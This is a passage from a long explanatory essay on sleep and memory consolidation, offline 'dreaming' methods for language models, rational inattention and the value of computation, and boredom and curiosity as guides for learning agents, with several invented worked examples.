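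This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new. It happens because both birds share the number for feathers. If each bird had its own entry, as in the hippocampus, learning about penguins could not affect what the network knew about robins, but the network would have no basis for guessing about a sparrow. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* makes the same point about the cortex, whose dense, overlapping connections let it generalise but also stop it from learning new facts quickly without overwriting old ones.

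The solution is to alternate the two examples. When the network trains on the robin again, it corrects the error of 0.5 by adding 0.25 to each number, giving 0.25 for feathers and 0.75 for a light body. Training on the penguin again returns feathers to 0. The robin's score is now 0.75, so its error has halved, and it halves again each time the network goes through both examples. The numbers approach 0 for feathers and 1 for a light body, which are right for both birds. *A complementary systems account of word learning* explains that larger networks can also absorb new material only slowly, and only if they keep training on the old material alongside it.

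Outside a laboratory, experience rarely arrives in such a mixture. Someone who moves to a new city may not see the old one for months. The theory therefore proposes that the hippocampus supplies the mixture by reactivating stored experiences when little new information is coming in, as in sleep, and so trains the cortex a little at a time. Recordings from animals support part of this. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes what neuroscientists call replay, in which hippocampal cells that are active when an animal is in a particular place repeat their patterns of activity in sped-up form during rest and sleep.

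Replay also happens during waking rest, so it doesn't require sleep, and its occurrence doesn't prove that the animal's memory depends on it. Researchers also disagree about where memories end up. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* contrasts the standard account, in which memories move out of the hippocampus, with multiple trace theory, in which the hippocampus stores a new trace each time a person recalls something.

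Replay may not copy the day's events exactly. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* cites experiments in which infants and adults were better at applying a category to new examples after sleep. It argues that replaying typical examples would be more efficient than storing and replaying thousands of real ones. The experiments used small sets of carefully controlled material, so it is unclear how well they describe ordinary learning.

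Mixing old and new material also isn't always best for people. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that people learn better from separate blocks of material when a simple rule governs it, and from a mixture when there is no such rule. Working out a rule depends less on gradual changes to connections, the kind of learning most prone to this interference.

### Upkeep

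Tononi and Cirelli proposed a different role for deep sleep in their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. Learning during the day strengthens more of the synapses between nerve cells than it weakens. Stronger synapses use more energy, and a synapse near its maximum strength cannot strengthen much further to record anything else. On this hypothesis, deep sleep weakens synapses throughout the brain. If it reduces two of them from strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.64 and 0.32, the first is still twice as strong as the second, so the memory survives but takes less energy to maintain. The hypothesis would also explain why slow-wave activity rises after a long day, since there is more strengthening to undo.

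One objection is that replay should strengthen the synapses that carry the replayed memory. Neuroscientists often assume a Hebbian rule, by which a connection gets stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) draws on this research to design a learning method for machines. It describes general weakening as a function of deep sleep, but associates REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, with selectively strengthening new synapses. Supporters of general weakening can answer that most synapses weaken while a few escape, but this is a more modest claim, and it needs some other process to select the ones that escape.

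In the sleep-restriction results, lapses keep rising over two weeks of short nights, but slow-wave activity levels off. If slow-wave activity reflected how much strengthening the brain has to undo, and a backlog made people less alert, slow-wave activity should keep rising along with lapses. Either slow waves are a poor measure of the backlog or the backlog isn't what makes people less alert.

Sleep may maintain the body in other ways. Some researchers have proposed that fluid washes waste out of the brain faster during sleep, though experiments in mice have had conflicting results. *A review of sleep deprivation studies evaluating the brain transcriptome* cites reports that lack of sleep can kill rats and fruit flies sooner than lack of food. Keeping an animal awake that long also puts it under great stress, so these experiments can't show exactly what killed it, but they suggest that sleep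 does more than help an animal remember things.

### What a machine inherits

A language model with fixed weights doesn't need sleep. The formula for its next token has no term for time since the last rest, so the model has nothing like sleep pressure. The computers that run it need repairs, but another computer can run the same weights in the meantime. The model also has nothing to consolidate, because it doesn't learn anything lasting from a conversation. What it picks up stays in the context and disappears with it. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

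A network that continues to learn can lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* lists the remedies researchers had tried by 2020. Retraining the network on the old data together with the new works, but requires keeping all the old data. Researchers had also trained networks on imitations of the old data generated by a model, or frozen the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks, but both methods limited what or how the network could learn. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) reports that training on generated imitations is surprisingly efficient in toy examples. Larger problems are harder because the imitations have to be good enough to learn from.

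Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) then tested a method closer to biological sleep in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*. They trained networks on a series of tasks and then ran them offline on noisy input, using a Hebbian rule to adjust their connections. The networks recovered old tasks they would otherwise have forgotten, and patterns from earlier learning reappeared without the original examples. The result supports the idea that offline activity can protect old knowledge even when nobody has kept the old data. These networks were far smaller than a language model, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for one.

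### Offline processing for language models

Since 2025, several groups have used the words "sleep" and "dreaming" for processing that a language model does between tasks. Their methods differ most in whether they change the text the model reads, a temporary memory inside it, or its lasting parameters.

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) changed only the text the model works from. A model often has background material, such as a document or a company's code, before anyone asks about it. In the idle time before a question arrived, they had the model work out what users might ask, draw useful conclusions, and rewrite the material to include them. The model then answered questions from the rewritten version.

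Lin and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, splitting each one into background and a final question. Models given the rewritten background reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens at question time. More offline processing raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on a harder set. OpenAI's o1 gained little, and on the easier set, models that could write long answers did slightly better with the original background. The researchers suggest that the rewritten version may contain distracting material. The method helped more when the question was easy to predict from the background.

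When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question was lower by a factor of up to 2.5. This assumes that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting as it does offline, so the saving would shrink if the prices were closer. The method is mostly preparation for later questions, and it resembles memory consolidation only in that the model reworks information it already has.

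Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a commercial version called dreaming, which the company announced in May (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A scheduled process reviews an agent's past sessions and stored notes, looks for recurring mistakes and successful ways of working, and reorganises the notes for later sessions. Developers can let it change the notes automatically or check the changes first. Dreaming works between sessions and can combine lessons from several agents, whereas compaction summarises the context so that the same session can continue. The legal software company Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in its own tests, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic doesn't describe how Harvey ran them. Dreaming changes stored text, so a bad lesson is easier to find and delete than it would be in a model's weights.

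In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) use networks with trained weights, which stay the same during use, and fast weights, a fixed-size internal memory that the networks update as they read. When the context is full, the model stops taking input, goes over the whole context several times to update the fast weights, and clears the context. It must then answer from the fast weights, without the original text.

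In one test, the model read four rows of 24 zeros and ones, losing access to each row before it read the next. It then had to give the first digit of each row after a fixed rule had transformed the row 32 times. With one pass over each row, the model was right about 10% of the time, close to chance. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four to more than 30%. The amount of information to store stayed the same, so the extra passes helped by giving the model more time to process it.

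Lee and colleagues found smaller gains on mathematics word problems with two existing models. With four passes, one model's accuracy rose from 42% to 62% on problems that needed six arithmetic operations and from 21% to 27% on problems that needed eight. With six passes, the other model's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the six-operation problems and from 35% to 39% on the eight-operation ones. All of these comparisons gave the models the same amount of training data, and they don't show that a model with one pass could never learn the tasks. Training time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

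Behrouz and colleagues went furthest, because their method changes a model's lasting parameters. In the consolidation stage, the model activates a small set of new parameters and trains them to reproduce what it could do before the update, while all older parameters stay frozen. In the dreaming stage, the model writes its own practice material, trains on it, and learns to write more of the kind that improves its performance.

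They tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had learned from, without access to the text. A model that had not learned from the passages answered 31.9% correctly. Ordinary training on a single passage raised this to 33.4%, while the best version of their method reached 48.9%. Without dreaming, the method reached 35.7%. When the model learned 200 passages in one run, the best version reached 46.2%, compared with 32.0% for ordinary training. An earlier method that also trained models on their own writing scored 46.7% on a single passage and 43.2% on 200, so most of the improvement came from the practice material, and the rest of the new design added a few points.

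Their most direct test of forgetting involved learning to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, that were not part of the models' original training. A model that learned only from examples in its context did well with one language at a time but much worse after learning both in sequence. With three stages of consolidation, the new method nearly matched the single-language scores. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The method solved 80% of visual puzzles, compared with 72.5% for the earlier method, but the test used only eight held-out puzzles. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it raised an existing model's score by less than a percentage point.

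These results show that some language models do better on particular tasks with sleep. They don't establish that language models need it, despite the title, and the tests don't cover years of continual learning, where forgetting would matter most.

### Does learning require time offline?

Sleep restores people's alertness and clears waste, and the body clock fits sleep to day and night. These functions depend on having a body and don't follow from the need to learn. Sleep also protects old knowledge from new learning and helps turn many particular experiences into something more general, and these functions do follow from the need to learn. Any system that stores many things in the same connections and meets them one after another has to protect what it already knows. Generalizing can take more computation than there is time for while the experiences are arriving.

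It is harder to say whether machines need an equivalent of synaptic weakening, because the hypothesis that sleep weakens synapses is uncertain. An artificial network's weights can also grow too large during training, but developers usually control this by shrinking all the weights slightly at every step. If the hypothesis is right, machines also need to weaken their connections, but they don't need a separate period like sleep to do it.

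A developer who has kept the original training data can also protect old knowledge without replay, by mixing that data with the new data and retraining the model. Behrouz and colleagues accept that this works, but say it costs too much to do often. A brain can't keep an exact record of everything that has happened to it, so it has to reconstruct the past, and a machine would have to do the same if its data were too large or too private to keep.

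Lee and colleagues note that a sleeping animal can't respond to the outside world, which suggests that sleep brings some large benefit. A company can avoid this interruption in a model by training one copy while another answers users, and then replacing the old copy with the new one. A system that learns continually may therefore need replay, or some other way to protect what it knows, but never need to stop working.

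## Would a reasoner without human limits still have to ration attention?

A machine that never has to stop working still can't think about everything. The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) quotes at length. Simon used his neighbours' pet rabbits as an example. As the rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce because they eat it. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The result usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

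Even a reasoner that never tires has to ration attention if processing information uses a limited resource and there is more information than that resource can cover.

### A price on information

Christopher Sims turned this idea into a theory called rational inattention, in which people ignore information because processing it costs more than it is worth. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that what a person observes can affect what they do only through a channel of limited capacity. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, replace the fixed capacity with a price. A reasoner in their version maximises

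expected payoff − c × I(world; signal)

The signal is whatever the reasoner learns before acting, and c is the penalty per unit of information. I is the mutual information between the world and the signal, or how much the signal reduces the reasoner's uncertainty on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, −Σ p × ln(p), where p is the probability of each possible state of the world. Entropy is about 0.69 when there are two equally likely states and zero when the reasoner knows the state.

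The reasoner chooses what kind of information to get as well as how much. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of a bank balance. If overdraft fees are high, it makes sense to read the balance closely only when it starts with a minus sign.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that the best strategy leads to choices that follow a logit rule. If the options look equally good beforehand, the probability of choosing option i is

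exp(payoff of i ÷ c) ÷ sum of exp(payoff ÷ c) over all the options

A transformer uses the same kind of formula to turn scores into attention weights, and c has the same place in the formula as a language model's temperature. The resemblance is only mathematical, because c describes how much a reasoner must give up to get information, while a user or developer sets the temperature, and raising it saves no computation.

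In a simple case of the rule, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and the reasoner gets a payoff of 1 for guessing correctly and 0 otherwise. Guessing correctly with probability p takes 0.69 + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p) units of information. As p increases, the expected payoff rises at a rate of 1 and the penalty for acquiring information rises at a rate of c × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The two rates are equal when p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1 ÷ c)).

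| Price c | Accuracy | Share of the uncertainty removed | Amount spent on information | Payoff after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 4% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 47% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 87% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.07 | 0.93 |

At a price of 1, the reasoner is wrong more than a quarter of the time, even though it is working correctly. Certainty would cost 0.69 and raise the expected payoff by only 0.5 over a blind guess. Accuracy approaches 100% as the price falls to zero, but the reasoner accepts some risk of error at any price above zero.

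As information takes less effort to process, the total effort the reasoner puts into the question rises at first, because it processes much more information. The total then falls, because a question with two possible answers contains limited uncertainty. Attention stops being scarce if the reasoner has only this question to answer, but if it has an endless supply of others, it can put the effort it saves into those.

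### When it isn't worth looking

The reasoner's prior beliefs also matter. Suppose c is 0.5 and one state is 80% likely. The reasoner is still 88% accurate, but it now guesses the likelier state 89% of the time. It recognises the likelier state 98% of the time when it occurs, but the rarer one only 47% of the time. If the likelier state were more than 88% likely, the reasoner would guess it every time without looking, because the gain in accuracy wouldn't justify the attention.

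The same reasoning applies to people on a long watch for rare signals. If one movement in a hundred is a signal, and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, looking is worthwhile only when c is below about 0.22. Above that, the watcher has reason to stop looking altogether, not just to report fewer signals.

Rational inattention can also be unfair. In an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, an employer rejects applicants from a group it expects to be well below the standard and hires applicants from a group it expects to be well above it, without examining the applicants in either group individually. A small difference in expectations can therefore become a much larger difference in hiring.

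The theory also explains how to divide attention between several things. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider a manager who sets a price while market conditions change, and whose losses grow with the square of the error. If changes follow a bell curve, the best weight to give new information, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

1 − c ÷ (2 × stakes × variance), or 0 if that is negative

The stakes are how much harm an error of a given size does, and the variance is how much the condition tends to change. With the stakes and c, the penalty per unit of information, both at 1, a condition with a variance of 5 gets a weight of 0.9, one with a variance of 1 gets 0.5, and one with a variance of 0.5 gets none. If c doubles, the first gets 0.8 and the second gets none. A good reasoner with less attention available therefore drops some things entirely and hardly cuts back on others.

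Mutual information isn't always the right measure of how much effort a judgment takes. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, even though either answer removes the same amount of uncertainty. They think the measure works best when a person can ask exactly the question they need answered, and when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. A driver, for example, knows where to look for road signs, but may not look in the right place when the car in front bursts a tyre.

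### When to stop thinking

The problem 4,817 × 263 contains all the information needed to solve it, but someone who reads it still doesn't know the answer until they do the multiplication. Rational inattention mainly concerns information from outside, so we need another theory to account for the resources that thinking itself uses.

Around 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald asked how a program with limited time should choose its calculations. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) traces the idea to Ronald Howard's earlier work on the value of information. Howard asked how much learning a fact is worth to a decision-maker, and Russell and Wefald asked how much the result of a calculation is worth.

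*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the reasoner's decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act.

Thinking has value only when it might lead to a better action. Suppose option A is worth 10 for certain, and option B is equally likely to be worth 6 or 12. Without further thought the reasoner should take A, because B is worth 9 on average. If it works out what B is worth, it will switch to B half the time and get 12, which raises its average payoff to 11. The calculation is worth doing if the resources it uses up are worth less than 1. If B could be worth only 6 or 9, the calculation would have no value, because A would be the better choice either way.

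The value of a calculation is harder to judge when the benefit comes only after several steps. Suppose B's value is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 1 or 6, and working out each part takes 0.1 off the reasoner's total. If the first part is 6, B is worth 9.5 on average, which is still less than A. The first calculation therefore seems worthless by itself, and a reasoner that looks only one step ahead would never start. But a quarter of the time both parts are 6 and B is worth 12, which is 2 more than A. Checking the first part and then, if it is 6, the second gains the reasoner 0.5 on average. The calculations take off only 0.15 on average, because half the time the reasoner stops after one.

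Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation because choosing the best calculation is itself a calculation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that solving this problem exactly is intractable, as Russell and Wefald acknowledged. But the paper adds that giving some thought to what to compute can work better than giving it none or trying to choose perfectly. Programs that look only one step ahead have beaten programs that don't consider the value of their calculations.

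### Can a theory of costs explain anything at all?

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining how people think by finding the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the opportunity cost of the time and mental resources it uses. Kurzban and colleagues also use opportunity cost in their theory of fatigue, but Lieder and Griffiths apply it to how people choose a way of thinking, and their account doesn't require people to feel the cost.

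A researcher first describes the problem that a mental ability solves, then guesses which operations the mind can perform and how much time and effort each takes. The researcher then works out the best method under those assumptions, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly done this calculation in advance, so people don't do it in their heads but follow simple rules, such as taking the first option that is good enough.

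Using this method, Holmes and Cohen found that people gather too much evidence in experiments where they earn points for correct judgments, such as which way most of a group of dots is moving. They would earn more by deciding sooner and moving on to the next question. This is surprising because researchers often conclude that people think too little and decide too quickly.

The obvious objection is that a researcher can invent a penalty to fit any behaviour. If people take too long over the dots, perhaps mistakes feel worse to them than the lost points suggest. If they ignore free information, perhaps reading it takes effort. Someone who gives too little weight to a stated probability may be making the best use of a distorted impression of it, or making poor use of a more accurate one. Their choices could look the same either way.

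Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) formally support the objection in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*. They consider a large family of standard models in which people choose on the basis of payoffs plus random noise. For any model in this family, they show that a rationally inattentive person with a suitable cost of information can have the same choice probabilities. A rational inattention model's good fit to one set of choices is therefore weak evidence that people are weighing costs.

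Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must base the costs they assume on evidence or test them separately. They concede to some of their critics that finding the right constraints is difficult and needs a better method. The reply works if researchers follow the rule. For example, the theory implies that someone who is 73% accurate in the two-state case has a price of 1, and should be 88% accurate if the payoff for a correct guess doubles. If they are only 78% accurate, the theory with that kind of cost is wrong, and a researcher who picks a new price to fit the result is no longer testing it. The result from Fosgerau and colleagues applies to one fixed set of prior beliefs, so researchers can also test a proposed cost by changing what people expect.

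With machines, researchers have less room to make up figures for the resources that reasoning uses, because a developer can count the tokens a model produces, time them and measure the electricity. Russell and others originally developed this approach for machines. They called a program bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same hardware would do better. At least one such program always exists for any given hardware. But somebody still has to decide how much a right answer is worth, and measuring the resources a program uses doesn't settle that.

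### How much should a language model think?

Every token a language model produces uses money, time and energy. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which often helps on difficult problems. This reasoning is also made of tokens, so the model or its developer has to decide how much of it to produce.

In this invented example, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost one cent and improve a model's accuracy on three questions as follows.

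| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy after 1,000 tokens | Gain if a right answer is worth 10 cents | Gain if it is worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 0.1 cents | 10 cents |
| Moderate | 40% | 80% | 4 cents | $4 |
| Very hard | 5% | 8% | 0.3 cents | 30 cents |

If a right answer is worth 10 cents, only the moderate question justifies the reasoning, but if it is worth $10, all of them do. Writing a page about an easy question therefore wastes tokens in the first case and is sensible in the second. The right amount of thinking depends on how much it improves the answer, and the hardest questions may not benefit most.

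Lee and colleagues ran experiments in which models went over their context several times. For one model, going from one pass to four helped more than three times as much on problems with six arithmetic steps as on problems with eight. This is only a rough guide to how a model should divide its effort, because the models were trained to use a particular number of passes and didn't choose how many to make.

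As with the two-part option, the first thousand tokens spent on a problem may achieve nothing by themselves but make the next thousand useful. A model that stops as soon as progress stalls will therefore think too little about problems that need a long derivation, though one that always continues will waste tokens on problems it can't solve.

Working out the value of every further token would itself take a lot of computation, so developers can try to teach a model in advance when to stop, much as Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning did for people. In *Learning to select computations*, a program loses reward for each computation and learns when to compute and when to stop. Developers can do something similar with a language model by rewarding correct answers during training and subtracting a small penalty for each token.

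Under a high penalty on longer reasoning, the model learns to answer quickly and gets more of the difficult questions wrong. With no penalty, it has no incentive to stop while further reasoning might help even slightly. Using the same penalty for every question also teaches the model to make the same trade-off between accuracy and length of reasoning for a pub quiz question as for a drug dose, unless the training rewards the correct dose more highly.

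Some developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does, with settings such as low, medium and high. This works like changing c. The user knows what a right answer is worth but often can't tell how difficult the question is. The model may have a better idea of the difficulty, but may not know what depends on the answer. Using one setting for every question will therefore give some questions too much reasoning and others too little. It would be better for the user to say how much a mistake would matter and for the model to decide how much reasoning each question needs.

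### What stays scarce when there are more copies?

Someone filling in a tax return can't plan a holiday at the same time, so working on the return uses time they could have spent planning the holiday. A company that wants a language model to do both can run two instances, so work on the tax return doesn't take time away from planning the holiday.

The opportunity cost then falls on whoever controls the computers. If a company can always rent another processor for $2 an hour, it should run every task worth more than $2 an hour, and doing one task doesn't rule out another. But processors take time to build, and a company may already be using all of its own. Suppose running a processor costs $1 an hour in electricity, and a task worth $20 is waiting. A task worth $3 would more than pay for its electricity, but running it would cost $20, the value of the task it delays.

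Running more copies of a reasoner can't speed up steps that must happen in order. Suppose a job takes one copy ten hours, and two of those hours are steps that each depend on the one before. If the other eight hours of work can be divided freely, eight copies would finish the job in three hours, and 80 would finish in two hours and six minutes. No number of copies would finish in less than two hours, so the remaining limit is the speed of a single copy.

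Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, because they compute the same probabilities from the same context. If a question has two possible answers and each instance has a 60% chance of choosing the right one, a majority vote of 101 separate instances will be right about 98% of the time. If each instance has only a 40% chance, the vote will be right about 2% of the time. Adding copies reduces the effect of chance, but if the model is usually wrong on a question, the majority almost certainly will be too. Correcting the error requires different information, a different model or some way to check the answer.

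Somebody also has to read what all these copies produce. Simon wrote that a computer or a new department saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more of the information that others used to receive than it produces. Suppose 100 instances each read 500 pages and write a two-page summary. Together they reduce 50,000 pages to 200, but a manager who would otherwise have read only 50 of the original pages now has 150 more to read. At two minutes a page, the summaries would take nearly seven hours. Another instance could condense them to two pages, but the company would then have to trust that instance to know what the manager needs to see.

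## What is boredom for, and do learning agents need it?

Deciding what deserves attention includes deciding when to move on. People often move on because they get bored, without any calculation. Boredom is unpleasant, but several researchers think it helps people learn. If they are right, a learning machine may need something that serves the same purpose.

### What makes something boring

*The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues, 2012) defines boredom in terms of attention. On this account, bored people can't engage their attention with what they need for a satisfying activity, dwell on this failure, and blame it on their surroundings. Someone who happily daydreams through a lecture is therefore inattentive but not bored.

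Westgate and Wilson (2018), in *Boring thoughts and bored minds*, argue that people get bored when they have trouble paying attention, and also when what they are doing doesn't serve any goal they care about, even if they can concentrate on it. Across 14 studies with 1,364 people, trouble paying attention and lack of meaning each predicted boredom independently. In a simulation of air traffic control, the people who found the task too easy or too hard were the most bored, while frustration rose with difficulty. The underload account of the vigilance decrement covers only tasks that are too easy.

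Elpidorou (2018) argues in *The bored mind is a guiding mind* that boredom makes people aware that their situation is unsatisfactory and moves them to pursue a new goal. Researchers disagree about what triggers boredom. Proposed triggers include a need for novelty and the rising opportunity cost that Kurzban and colleagues use to explain effort.

*In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) finds both explanations incomplete. A regular family meal is familiar without being boring, and experimental art can be new and still bore people. Effort and fatigue may also signal opportunity costs, so opportunity cost alone can't distinguish boredom from them. Danckert and Elpidorou propose that people compare how engaged they are with how engaged they want to be, and feel bored when the two differ. In one study they describe, people with nothing to do were more bored in a room with things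 they weren't allowed to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, than in an empty room.

The proposal accounts for many kinds of boredom partly because the desired level of engagement can be almost anything. Unless researchers measure or change that level beforehand, they can explain any result by assuming that people wanted more.

### Alone with a shock button

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiments on having nothing to do. In most of its 11 studies, people sat alone without their phones for 6 to 15 minutes and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. In one study, 15 people did this at home while another 15 read, listened to music or browsed the web. Average enjoyment was 3.2 out of 9 for thinking and 6.9 for the other activities.

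In the shock study, participants first tried a mild electric shock and said how much they would pay to avoid another. Then they spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and a button that delivered the same shock. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man did it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they shocked themselves.

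Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. Most of the 42 participants never pressed the button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Participants had rated the shock 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral, so it was hardly painful. Those who shocked themselves enjoyed the thinking period about as much as those who didn't. When asked why they had pressed the button, 14 of the 18 mentioned curiosity or interest and only 4 mentioned boredom.

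In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) point out that they initially expected people to enjoy thinking. Giving people time to plan pleasant thoughts did not help.

Eder, Maas and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022). They set each person's shock above the level that person found slightly painful. In the first of their four experiments, participants had four buttons, for a familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock, so anyone who wanted only a distraction could have used the weaker one. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most tried all four buttons. On average, participants rated the thinking period as slightly pleasant. In a later experiment, helping people to think pleasant thoughts did not reduce the shocks.

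These results count against the idea that people press the button to escape from thinking, but less against the idea that boredom makes people look for something new. In the first experiment, people who were more bored gave themselves more shocks (a rank correlation of 0.31), though anyone given four labelled buttons would probably be tempted to try them. When other researchers made people watch the same 85-second clip of indoor tennis for an hour, more than 90% shocked themselves, on average 22 times.

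### Boredom and information

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, asked whether boredom depends on how much people can still learn. In their first experiment, 25 students predicted numbers between 0 and 100 and earned more points for closer predictions. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so players could improve. In others the numbers were completely random, and in the rest the screen showed each number before players predicted it.

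The students were most bored by the games whose answers they already knew, less bored by the random games, and least bored by the games in which they could improve. If boredom depended only on what people can learn, the random games and the games with known answers would be equally boring, since players can learn nothing from either. The random games may have been less boring because players need a while to realise that random numbers have no pattern.

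In the second experiment, players could leave a game at any time and start another. The games with known answers paid the most, because cash bonuses rose with scores and anyone could score perfectly on every turn. But nobody played any of these games to the end, and players stayed longest in the games where they could learn.

In the third experiment, 40 students spent 20 minutes playing games in which they chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. Those expecting to watch an interesting video afterwards rated the games as more boring than those expecting to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Students who were more bored also tried the less familiar option more often, but only in games long enough for them to use what they learned.

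The experiments were small, with about ten people in each group of the third, and some of the statistics don't match the stated number of participants, but the results agree well with each other. The third experiment also shows that boredom isn't a precise guide, because the students couldn't start the video any sooner by losing interest in the task.

### When to leave

In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which gives an exact rule for when a foraging animal should leave a patch of food. Food in the patch gets harder to find the longer the animal stays, but reaching a fresh patch takes time. To get the most food in the long run, the animal should leave when its current rate of return falls to the average rate it can get elsewhere, counting travel time.

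If G(t) is the food gathered after t minutes in a patch and T is the travel time, the long-run average is G(t) ÷ (T + t). Another minute in the patch raises this average only if it yields more than the average itself, so the best moment to leave is when

rate of return now = G(t) ÷ (T + t)

In this invented example, someone picks berries from identical bushes that are either 3 or 10 minutes apart.

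| Minutes at the bush | Berries picked in the last minute | Total | Average per minute, 3 minutes apart | Average per minute, 10 minutes apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.00 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 4.20 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 4.67 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 5 | 33 | **4.71** | 2.36 |
| 5 | 4 | 37 | 4.63 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 3 | 40 | 4.44 | **2.50** |
| 7 | 2 | 42 | 4.20 | 2.47 |

If the bushes are 3 minutes apart, the picker should leave after four minutes, because the fifth would bring in only 4 berries and the average, including the walk, is 4.71 a minute. If the bushes are 10 minutes apart, the picker should stay for six minutes, because the alternatives are worse even though the bush is the same.

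The theorem assumes that returns diminish and that the picker knows the average rate of return. A mathematician may make no progress on a proof for weeks and then finish it in an afternoon, but one who followed the rule strictly would give up on the first day.

Geana and colleagues compare leaving a task for more information to leaving a patch for more food. Their second experiment shows how seeking reward and seeking information can conflict. Points in the games with known answers never ran out, so a player who cared only about points should have stayed, while one who wanted information should have left at once.

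Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, use the same kind of trade-off to distinguish boredom from fatigue. They argue that fatigue signals the value of pausing to process what one already knows, as in the replay that neuroscientists have recorded in the hippocampus. Boredom signals the value of going out to find something new. Their account of exploration builds on a standard formula in which each option gets a bonus for being unfamiliar:

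bonus = √(2 × ln(all tries so far) ÷ tries of this option)

Suppose someone has tried option A 90 times and option B 10 times, with average payoffs of 0.7 and 0.4. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, which bring A to 1.02 and B to 1.36, so the formula selects B. If B keeps averaging 0.4, its bonus shrinks, and after 15 more tries A is ahead again. B's bonus then grows slowly while B is neglected, until the formula selects it again. Someone following the formula would therefore seem to tire of the familiar option, try the other for a while and then return.

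### Paying a machine to be curious

Around 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began building curiosity into learning programs. In Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, the program has one part that chooses actions and another, the world model, that learns to predict what will happen next. An early version rewarded the program in proportion to its prediction errors:

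reward for surprise = prediction error now

This sends the program towards things it predicts poorly, which is useful as long as it can learn to predict them. A television showing random static breaks the scheme because static is unpredictable. The error never falls, so the program can keep collecting reward by watching indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

The opposite rule fails too. An agent that tried only to keep its prediction errors small could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. Danckert and Elpidorou discuss this as a difficulty for theories in which the brain works by minimising prediction error.

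Schmidhuber's answer was to reward improvement:

reward for learning progress = earlier prediction error − prediction error now

The table compares the two rewards in three invented places.

| Place | Prediction error on visits 1 to 4 | Reward for surprise on visit 4 | Reward for learning progress on visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room with a puzzle | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
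| Noisy television | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

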